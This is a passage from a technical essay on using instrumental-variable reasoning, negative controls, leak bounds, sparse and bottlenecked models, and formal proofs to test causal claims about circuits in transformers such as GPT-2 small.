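This kind of agreement could easily arise in a residual stream. Suppose A adds 2 units along a direction and C adds 1 unit along the same direction. The mediator reads that direction and rises by 1 per unit. A bypass also reads it and adds 0.5 to Y per unit. The first stages are then 2 and 1, and the leaks are 1 and 0.5, as in the table.

In general, if the mediator rises by r and the bypass adds s for each unit along the direction, an activation that writes w units has

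π/γ = sw/rw = s/r

The amount a head writes to this direction cancels out of the ratio, so a hundred heads that wrote to it would act as one instrument and all give the same biased ratio.

Several S-inhibition heads could give matching estimates that are all wrong if the negative name movers, as well as the name movers, read the direction that Makelov and colleagues found after layer 8.

Injected vectors can also be less independent than they look. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many directions have almost no effect on the logits, so adding one of them to a steering vector changes the vector but not the model's behaviour. In experiments on five traits and two model families, the altered vectors behaved like the originals. Two vectors that point in different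 directions may therefore work through a component they share, so agreement between them is weak evidence of validity.

#### Relying on the valid instruments

Geneticists often have dozens of variants and expect some to be invalid. Yao and colleagues describe three assumptions that let them estimate the effect anyway:

- Leaks are unrelated to the strength of the first stage, so they average out over many instruments.
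- More than half of the instruments are valid, so the median ratio is correct.
- The valid instruments form the largest group with the same ratio, so the most common ratio is correct.

Data cannot test any of these assumptions, so researchers commonly compare results from methods that rely on different ones. A shared direction could make all three methods fail at once. It makes each leak proportional to the first stage, and if most of the available heads write to that direction, both the median and the most common ratio are 3.5.

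#### When valid instruments disagree

Valid instruments can also fail an overidentification test. If Y = h² and there is no bypass, an instrument that moves h from 0 to 1 gives a ratio of 1, while one that moves it from 0 to 2 gives a ratio of 2. The same can happen if the mediator is a bundle and the instruments move different parts of it. Kwon and Roth raise a similar issue with a version of the test that compares subgroups of people instead of instruments. That version is valid only if the mediator has the same effect in every subgroup.

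If instruments give different estimates, at least one instrument is invalid or the effect is not constant. Agreement does not confirm either assumption. With access to the network, a researcher can at least compare the directions in which the upstream activations write and choose instruments that have little in common. A researcher who can also hold the mediator fixed needs only one instrument.

### Negative controls

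A researcher who suspects a particular bypass can look for its side effects. *Instrumental Variables* (2021), a set of online notes, discusses a paper by Mellon that lists 176 potential exclusion violations in studies that use weather as an instrument. When a study uses weather to estimate the effect of one variable, every other variable that weather affects is a possible bypass. Similarly, whenever researchers find another component that a well-studied attention head affects, they have found another possible bypass.

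Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2025) describe how economists test for such threats in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*. They surveyed highly cited instrumental-variable studies in leading economics journals and found that 51% included some kind of falsification test. Lin and Liu found no such test in their sample of ten interpretability papers, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. The contrast is only suggestive because the interpretability sample is so small.

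#### Control outcomes

A negative control outcome is a variable that the instrument should be associated with only if the suspected alternative path exists. To estimate the effect of watching Fox News on the Republican vote, one study used the channel's number on local cable as an instrument for how much people watched it. Cable companies may have given the channel a better position in conservative areas, so the researchers checked whether its position was associated with the Republican vote in 1996, a proxy for how conservative an area already was.

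The control questions in the concept-injection experiments, which checked for a general bias towards "yes", have the same logic.

For the S-inhibition heads, a control outcome could be the difference between the logits of "the" and "a" at the end of the Mary and John sentence. The name movers copy names, so redirecting their attention should barely affect this difference, whereas a general disturbance of the later MLPs might. The test would have three steps:

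1. Change only the name movers' queries and confirm that the difference between "the" and "a" stays about the same. If it doesn't, choose another pair of words.
2. Change the S-inhibition heads' output and let everything else respond.
3. Measure the difference between "the" and "a" again.

A change in the last step would show that the heads affect the model's output by a route other than the name movers' queries, but it would not prove that this route affects the choice between "Mary" and "John". If there were no change, that would rule out only other routes that affect both pairs of words, "Mary" and "John" as well as "the" and "a". The negative name movers, for instance, could affect the names without affecting "the" and "a".

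Economists usually have to argue that a control outcome is suitable, but the first step tests this directly. A researcher who can carry out that step can also hold the queries fixed and measure the bypass in the outcome itself, so control outcomes are most useful for mediators such as recognition, which nobody knows how to set.

#### Control instruments

A negative control instrument resembles the real one but does not affect the mediator. A study of whether American food aid causes conflict used US wheat production as its instrument, since wheat is a staple of food aid. But the weather behind a good wheat harvest might affect conflict in some other way. Orange production depends on similar weather, but oranges are not used for food aid, so an association between orange production and conflict would suggest that this was happening.

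The comparison has to hold wheat production constant. Otherwise, oranges could be associated with conflict just because good years for oranges are also good years for wheat. Danieli and colleagues found that only 24% of the papers that used such tests reported controlling for the original instrument. They also warn that a valid design can fail the test because the researcher assumes a straight-line relationship where the real one is curved.

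Neither mistake is hard to avoid in a transformer. The experimenter can change the control while leaving the original instrument alone, and can compare the resulting outputs without fitting a line. The control can also come from within the instrument, because an activation is a vector and the mediator may respond to only some of its directions. Suppose

h = z₁ + z₂

Y = 3h + z₁

Changing z from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves h at 1 but lowers Y from 4 to 3. This comparison refutes exclusion without setting h directly. It also avoids the difficulty with continuous mediators, because the two settings of the instrument give exactly the same value of the mediator.

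Makelov and colleagues effectively ran this test when they patched only the part of their direction that the name movers' query matrices map to zero. The logit difference still fell, but some of the signal could have reached a name mover indirectly. Recording the queries during the patch would show whether they changed.

If Y does not change, the result covers only the directions the researcher tried, so another part of the instrument could still bypass the mediator.

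### Bounds for leaky instruments

If a leak is likely but small, a researcher can report a range for the effect instead of assuming that exclusion holds exactly. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012) took this approach with instruments that may have a small direct effect on the outcome. Rearranging the bias formula gives

β = ratio − π/γ

In the toy network, the ratio is 3.5 and the first stage is 2. If the leak is between −1 and 1, dividing it by the first stage gives an error of at most 0.5, so the true effect is between 3 and 4. The true value, 3, is at the edge of this range because the actual leak is as large as the limit allows. A researcher who assumed a leak of at most 0.5 would get a range of 3.25 to 3.75, which excludes the true value.

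A weak instrument gives a much wider range. If h were 0.2z, the ratio would be 8, and the same limit on the leak would give a range of 3 to 13.

The researcher can also assume a value for h's effect and calculate how large the leak would have to be. If h had no effect, the leak would have to account for the whole total effect of 7. If a leak that large is implausible, the researcher can reject the claim that h has no effect, even without knowing the leak's exact size.

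Watson, Penn and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Causal Effects with Leaky Instruments*, extend this to several instruments in a linear model. The researcher sets a limit τ on the combined size of the leaks, or a separate limit for each instrument. For activations A and B from the earlier table, an effect of β would imply leaks of 7 − 2β and 3 − β. Measuring their combined size as the length of a vector gives

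√((7 − 2β)² + (3 − β)²) ≤ τ

With τ = 1, β must be between 3 and 3.8, a narrower range than A gives alone. With τ = 0.4, no value of β fits the data, because the smallest combined leak that does is about 0.45. If the linear model is right, the combined leak must therefore be larger than 0.4. With τ = 0.5, the method gives a range of about 3.3 to 3.5, which is narrow but excludes the true effect.

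The smallest leak that fits the data may be well below the real one. For A and C it is zero, since β = 3.5 would explain both total effects without any leak. Watson and colleagues propose a test of exclusion based on this minimum. Like an overidentification test, it can miss real leaks when the data can be explained without them. Whether the range contains the true value depends on the limit, which has to come from other knowledge.

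A researcher who can hold the mediator fixed can measure the leak instead of guessing its limit. In a linear network, the researcher can then subtract π/γ from the ratio, which gives 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. If nobody can set the mediator, researchers can use path patching to measure some of the known bypasses and get a rough idea of how large the leak might be. But the sum of those measurements is not a safe upper limit, because an unmeasured bypass could add to the leak.

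## Experiments and models that could narrow the gap

When the claimed route runs between two attention heads, researchers can directly measure any effect that travels by other routes, but only on the prompts they try. Better tests, or networks with fewer routes to test, could help them generalize from a sample of prompts to all prompts.

### A test protocol for one route

In GPT-2 small, L8H6 is an S-inhibition head and L9H9 is a name mover. An example claim is that L8H6's output at "to", the last position, affects the logit difference only through L9H9's query there. The counting rule used earlier gives 35,152 paths from L8H6 to the logits, only 2,704 of which pass through L9H9. The claim may well be false, but the same steps would test any claim of this kind.

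The researcher should choose a tolerance first. Noising L8H6 lowered the logit difference by 1.21 on average in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, so a tolerance of 5% would be about 0.06. For each prompt, the test is then:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save L8H6's output (z) and L9H9's query.
2. Take a replacement output (z′) for L8H6 from a second sentence.
3. Collect several natural values of the query: its original value, the value it takes when L8H6 changes to z′ and the rest of the model responds, and its values on two other sentences.
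4. For each query value x, run the original sentence twice with the query held at x, once with z and once with z′. Let everything else recompute.
5. Record the leak, Y(z′, x) − Y(z, x), separately for each prompt and each x.
6. Repeat with replacements from other kinds of sentence, such as one with the names in the opposite order, one with the roles swapped and one with three unrelated names.

The researcher needs several query values to catch gated bypasses, and several replacements because each replacement changes only part of the information in L8H6's output. The test takes roughly 25 short runs per prompt, which is little compute for a model this small.

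#### Finding the leak

If there is a leak, the researcher can look for the layer that carries it by keeping the query at x, setting L8H6 to z′, and resetting one later layer's output to its value from the run with z. If the leak disappears, it depends on that layer. The reverse test lets only that layer respond and resets all the other later layers. Both tests are useful because, as with noising and denoising, each can miss layers that the other finds. The researcher can then repeat both tests on the heads and the MLP inside a layer.

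If the researcher changes L8H6's output only at "to", the leak can't pass through another position, because "to" is the last one. If the researcher also changes its output at earlier positions, changing one position at a time would show which positions matter.

The first effect found to bypass the mediator will probably run through the other two name movers, which respond to the same signal. The researcher can add their queries to the mediator and test the wider claim, but should use new prompts, because results on the old ones influenced the choice of mediator. The negative name movers would be the next paths to check, since ablating L8H6 roughly halved their effect.

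#### What each result would mean

| Result | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| A leak above rounding error on one prompt | Exact exclusion is false |
| A leak above the tolerance on one prompt | Exclusion within the tolerance is false as a claim about every prompt |
| An average absolute leak clearly above the tolerance | Exclusion within the tolerance is false on average for this kind of prompt |
| No leak above the tolerance in the sample | Larger leaks are probably rare on prompts of this kind |

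The first three results refute a version of the exclusion restriction, while the last only bounds the leak. A leak that appears only when the query comes from a very different sentence refutes the claim for that combination of values, but it may run through a dormant route.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the researcher tests n independent prompts and finds no leak above the tolerance. If a share p of all such prompts would violate the claim, the chance of missing every violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate:

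p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 prompts violates the claim, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1%. With 3,000 prompts it is 0.1%, and a bound of one in a million would take 3 million prompts. If one of the 3,000 prompts violates the claim, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

The bound applies only to the distribution the prompts came from. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, so 3,000 such sentences would not justify a claim about news articles, or even about the romantic contexts in which *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* found some of the circuit's failures.

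The prompts also have to be independent. If a leak depends entirely on the template, then 3,000 sentences from 15 randomly chosen templates count as only 15 observations, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 18%. The bound also doesn't limit how large violations can be. A test of 3,000 prompts could easily miss a leak that reverses the model's answer on one prompt in 5,000.

The calculation is also invalid if the researcher adjusts the tolerance after seeing the results. Bugaud proposes a stricter routine, Predict-Intervene-Validate, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. The researcher registers a prediction before generating the test data, intervenes on the mechanism with proper controls, and checks whether the claim holds under new conditions without retuning.

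Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network, and rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses because they missed thresholds registered in advance. However, the framework applies to claims about populations of trained networks, while a claim about GPT-2 small alone needs a sample of prompts rather than networks.

### Searching for the largest leak

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly. The alternative is to search for the prompt, replacement and query value that maximize the leak.

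Suppose the researcher saves 1,000 natural outputs of L8H6 and 1,000 natural queries of L9H9. That gives a million combinations for every prompt, which is too many to run one by one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, describe a shortcut called attribution patching, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a patch. Here the estimate would be

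leak ≈ (z′ − z) · (gradient of Y with respect to z, with the query held at x)

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and the researcher can then use it to score all 1,000 replacements by simple multiplication. Scoring a million combinations therefore takes about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. The researcher runs only the most promising combinations in full.

The gradient-based estimate can be poor. If the leak is z² and z starts at 0, the gradient there is zero, even though moving z to 1 changes Y by 1. Mueller and colleagues also test versions with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the starting and ending values. That would detect this leak but require more passes through the model.

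The researcher could instead adjust z′ and x by gradient ascent, without using saved values. This usually finds larger leaks, but many may depend on activations that the model never produces. A leak found among saved activations is more relevant, although the combination of z′ and x may still be unnatural.

#### Using the mechanism to guide the search

Understanding the mechanism can suggest where to look. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied small OpenAI transformers that they had trained on Python code. One model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. They found that it averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and predicts two brackets when the average exceeds a threshold.

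The researchers realised that such a circuit should be easy to fool. A very long nested list would dilute the average, and an unmatched bracket in a comment would raise it. Both inputs fooled the full model, and the long list also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. Testing on a random sample of short, tidy lists would not have revealed either failure.

A similar approach for L8H6 would use sentences in which both names occur twice, so that the signal about which name is repeated becomes ambiguous.

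#### When a search fails

A single counterexample refutes the claim, but if the search finds none, a different method or more effort might still find one. The 3/n bound doesn't apply because the search did not choose its prompts at random. Researchers should therefore report how many combinations they tried and use a separate random sample to calculate the bound.

Researchers can also test the search itself by planting a leak. For example, they could add a small artificial connection from L8H6 to the logits that is active only on a few prompts, and see whether the search finds it. If the search misses planted leaks larger than the tolerance, its failure to find a real one is weak evidence that none exists.

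### Networks with known circuits

Planting a leak tests a method on one artificial bypass. Researchers can go further with networks whose whole circuit they know in advance.

The cleanest examples come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Since the program determines which components matter, a researcher can work out whether a given bypass exists and then count how often the protocol misses one or reports one that doesn't exist. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and most of the compiled models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined had almost no interaction between routes.

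*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise, with 85 transformers that its designers trained to follow the circuits of compiled ones. During training, they patch a component and penalise the network if its output differs from the compiled model's under the same patch. They also penalise the network when components outside the circuit affect its output. One of the transformers has six layers of four heads and follows a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. Training discourages bypasses in these networks but doesn't rule them out, so a small measured leak may be real.

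#### What the MIB benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network with a known Mary and John circuit. They used each method to rank all the connections by importance, then calculated how often a connection in the circuit ranked above one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing should score about 0.5. For GPT-2 small, whose true circuit nobody knows for certain, they measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's (0 is best).

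| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 small and the worst on the known circuit, where it ranked the wrong connection first 72% of the time. The two scores come from different networks, so exact patching may suit GPT-2 better. But nobody would have noticed the ranking errors without the known circuit.

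Mueller and colleagues suggest two explanations. Exact patching is slow, so they used fewer examples for it, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing many together. The second explanation is another reason to change all the bypasses at once in a complement test.

#### How far the results transfer

If a method misses bypasses in a network with a known circuit, researchers have little reason to trust it on GPT-2. Finding them there is less informative, because trained models have complications that the test networks lack, such as self-repair and overlapping features. Trained models may also have no single correct circuit.

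In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each attention head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers to preserve performance while switching off as many heads as possible. They repeated this ten times from different random starting points. On grammar tasks in the largest model, only 1.4% of heads came out as helpful in all ten runs, but 68.5% did in at least one. On mathematics, the figures were 25.3% and 75.0%.

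Many different sets of heads can therefore do the grammar tasks when others are switched off. Even if the intact model doesn't use all of these sets, a claim about one upstream head and one downstream head will probably often fail in such models.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, by Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, proposes a test for trained networks whose circuit nobody knows in advance. The researcher writes the proposed explanation as a program and interleaves it with the network. For instance, the researcher might run the network's early layers, convert the activations into the program's variables, and let the program finish. A valid explanation should give the same result wherever the switch takes place.

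This resembles a complement test in which the program's variables are the mediator. Only those variables are carried over at the switch, so anything that bypasses them is lost. Palumbo and colleagues applied the approach to one model that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together and another that does modular addition. Both tasks are exactly defined, so the program is much easier to write than one for ordinary language.

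### Models with fewer routes

Instead of testing thousands of routes in an ordinary transformer, researchers can train a model that has fewer of them.

#### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues forced most of their models' weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest model. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the stream's vector).

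They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in which the next token has two possible values. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing just the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

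One circuit determines whether a Python string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Its four main components have 41 connections in total to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A bypass could start only at one of the other 32, so a researcher could check them one at a time. The bracket-counting circuit is less tidy because its six main channels have 283 connections, and the smaller parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

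Sparse weights also make it possible to check the strongest version of exclusion, that every route from the instrument to the output passes through the mediator. The researcher traces every chain of nonzero weights between the instrument and the output. Even if all of these chains pass through the mediator, the signal could still bypass it through layer normalisation.

Gao and colleagues did not try to prove exclusion in this way. Their experiments show that the circuits are sufficient and necessary when the replacement values are averages, and they acknowledge that full confidence would require something closer to causal scrubbing.

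*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. These explanations could help a researcher judge what a possible bypass carries, although the same weight can play different roles in different circuits.

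Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. They have not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable ones.

Researchers have trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Changing a quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, which looked at whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results suggest that the two models represent the tasks in similar ways. But the ordinary model keeps all its own routes, some of which the sparse model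 may lack, so an exclusion claim that holds in the sparse model may fail in the ordinary one.

#### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck tries to make every prediction pass through a layer of named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built one into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. The bottleneck comes after the last transformer layer and splits the final vector h into three parts:

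h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the contribution of 33,732 labelled concepts, û is the contribution of 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns by itself, and ε is a residual. The output layer is linear and receives only h̄, so each logit is an exact sum of the three contributions.

The residual, however, is whatever the concepts fail to capture, ε = h − k̂ − û. Substituting this into the first equation gives

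h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

When the residual ε is present, the output layer receives exactly the vector it would have received without a bottleneck. Exclusion holds at that position if the mediator is k̂, û and ε together, but only because they contain the whole final state. If the mediator is the labelled concepts k̂ alone, both û and ε are possible bypasses.

Madsen and colleagues discourage the model from relying on ε by randomly removing it during training. They also measure how much of each logit comes from the concepts:

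concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

The concept contribution rose to 0.876 after a second stage of training and 0.893 after instruction tuning. The measure counts unlabelled concepts as concepts, so the share of the effect that bypasses the labelled ones could be more than 11%. It is also calculated for one token at a time, whereas a choice between two tokens depends on the difference between their logits. Suppose the labelled concepts add 8 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", while the residual adds 1 to "Mary" and subtracts 1 from "John". The concept contribution is 8/9, or 89%, for each name, but the whole difference between their logits comes from the residual.

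A researcher can measure the leak directly. If an upstream change alters h by Δh and the labelled contribution by Δk̂, then holding k̂ fixed leaves a change in the logit difference of

leak = (Δh − Δk̂) · (W_Mary − W_John)

where W_Mary and W_John are the output layer's weights for the two names. The researcher needs only the activations before and after the upstream change, with no separate run to hold the concepts fixed.

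Removing the residual altogether would close one bypass. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model but kept the residual because the model lost too much capability without it. Even with the residual removed, the unlabelled concepts would remain as another bypass. The training penalises linear dependence between labelled and unlabelled concepts, but an upstream change can still affect both.

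A concept can also encode more than its label suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that encodes gender too. An effect that passes through this concept satisfies the exclusion restriction if the mediator is defined as the activation, but not if it is defined as the topic of sport.

The bottleneck reduces performance much less than sparsity does, though the loss is hard to measure exactly. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Madsen and colleagues point out that the six models they compared it with were trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean of the five models in that comparison. To isolate the bottleneck's effect, they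 also trained smaller models with and without it, and concluded that the performance loss does not grow with scale.

Even a model with the bottleneck wouldn't help with the claim about L8H6 and L9H9. All the attention layers come before the bottleneck, so there are as many routes between them as in any other transformer.

### Proofs from the weights

Experiments cover only the inputs tested. For a small enough network, researchers can use the weights to prove a bound on performance that covers every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for transformers with a single attention head and no MLPs or normalisation. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest.

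They trained 151 such models, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues then proved lower bounds on accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. The more of this explanation they used, the shorter the proof could be:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
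| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into three paths and check each fully | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to skip cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate one path, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The shorter proofs use a method called pessimal ablation, which assumes that the unexplained parts of the model take whatever values would most reduce its accuracy. A proof that guarantees 70.2% accuracy therefore leaves open whether the model is right on the remaining inputs.

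#### Proving a bound on a bypass

One of the three paths goes directly from the last number to the output, around the attention head. If the head is the mediator, this path is the only bypass. Let D be the 64 × 64 table of what the path adds to each possible output for each possible last number. If someone holds the head's output fixed and changes the last number from t to t′, the difference between the logits of a and b changes by

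(D[t′, a] − D[t′, b]) − (D[t, a] − D[t, b])

The largest value of this expression over the whole table is the largest possible leak on any input. A short calculation could therefore prove, without sampling, that exclusion holds within a tolerance in this model.

Gross and colleagues proved a bound on accuracy but not on the leak. Their measurements suggest what a proof about the leak would show. The entries of D average about 2.5 in size, while attending fully to a number raises its logit by about 22 relative to the others. Exact exclusion is therefore false, though the leak is usually too small to change the answer.

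#### Why the bounds loosen with depth

In a deeper model, the signal on a bypass passes through further layers, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in each of them. Suppose that every layer can at most double an existing error and adds a new error of size e. The bound after one layer is e, after two layers 3e, and after L layers

(2ᴸ − 1)e

For 12 layers, as in GPT-2 small, this is 4,095e. The actual error may be far smaller, because errors in different directions partly cancel, but a proof can't assume this cancellation without explaining why it happens.

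Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. The table that determines the head's attention is the product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation of that product is accurate. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case.

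*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations and lists two later papers that use the method. In principle, a researcher can turn any explanation of a mechanism into a program that computes a worst-case bound, and a better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. A proof for a language model would also have to handle MLPs and normalisation, which Gross and colleagues left to future work.

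*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verifiers, programs that prove properties of a neural network, to find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. It also certifies circuits for a continuous range of patched values, not just the few that a researcher tries. This is close to a proof that a complement test would succeed for every replacement in the range. However, the experiments used image models, and the guarantee does not extend beyond the chosen region.

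For L8H6, a simple bound is available only for the shortest bypass, straight to the unembedding. If two natural outputs of the head differ by at most R, w is the direction that separates "Mary" from "John" in the logits, and the final scale factor stays fixed at σ, then

leak along this route ≤ R‖w‖/σ

The other bypasses run through the MLP in layer 8 or through layers 9 to 11, where a proof would have to bound the attention weights, the MLPs and the normalisation together.
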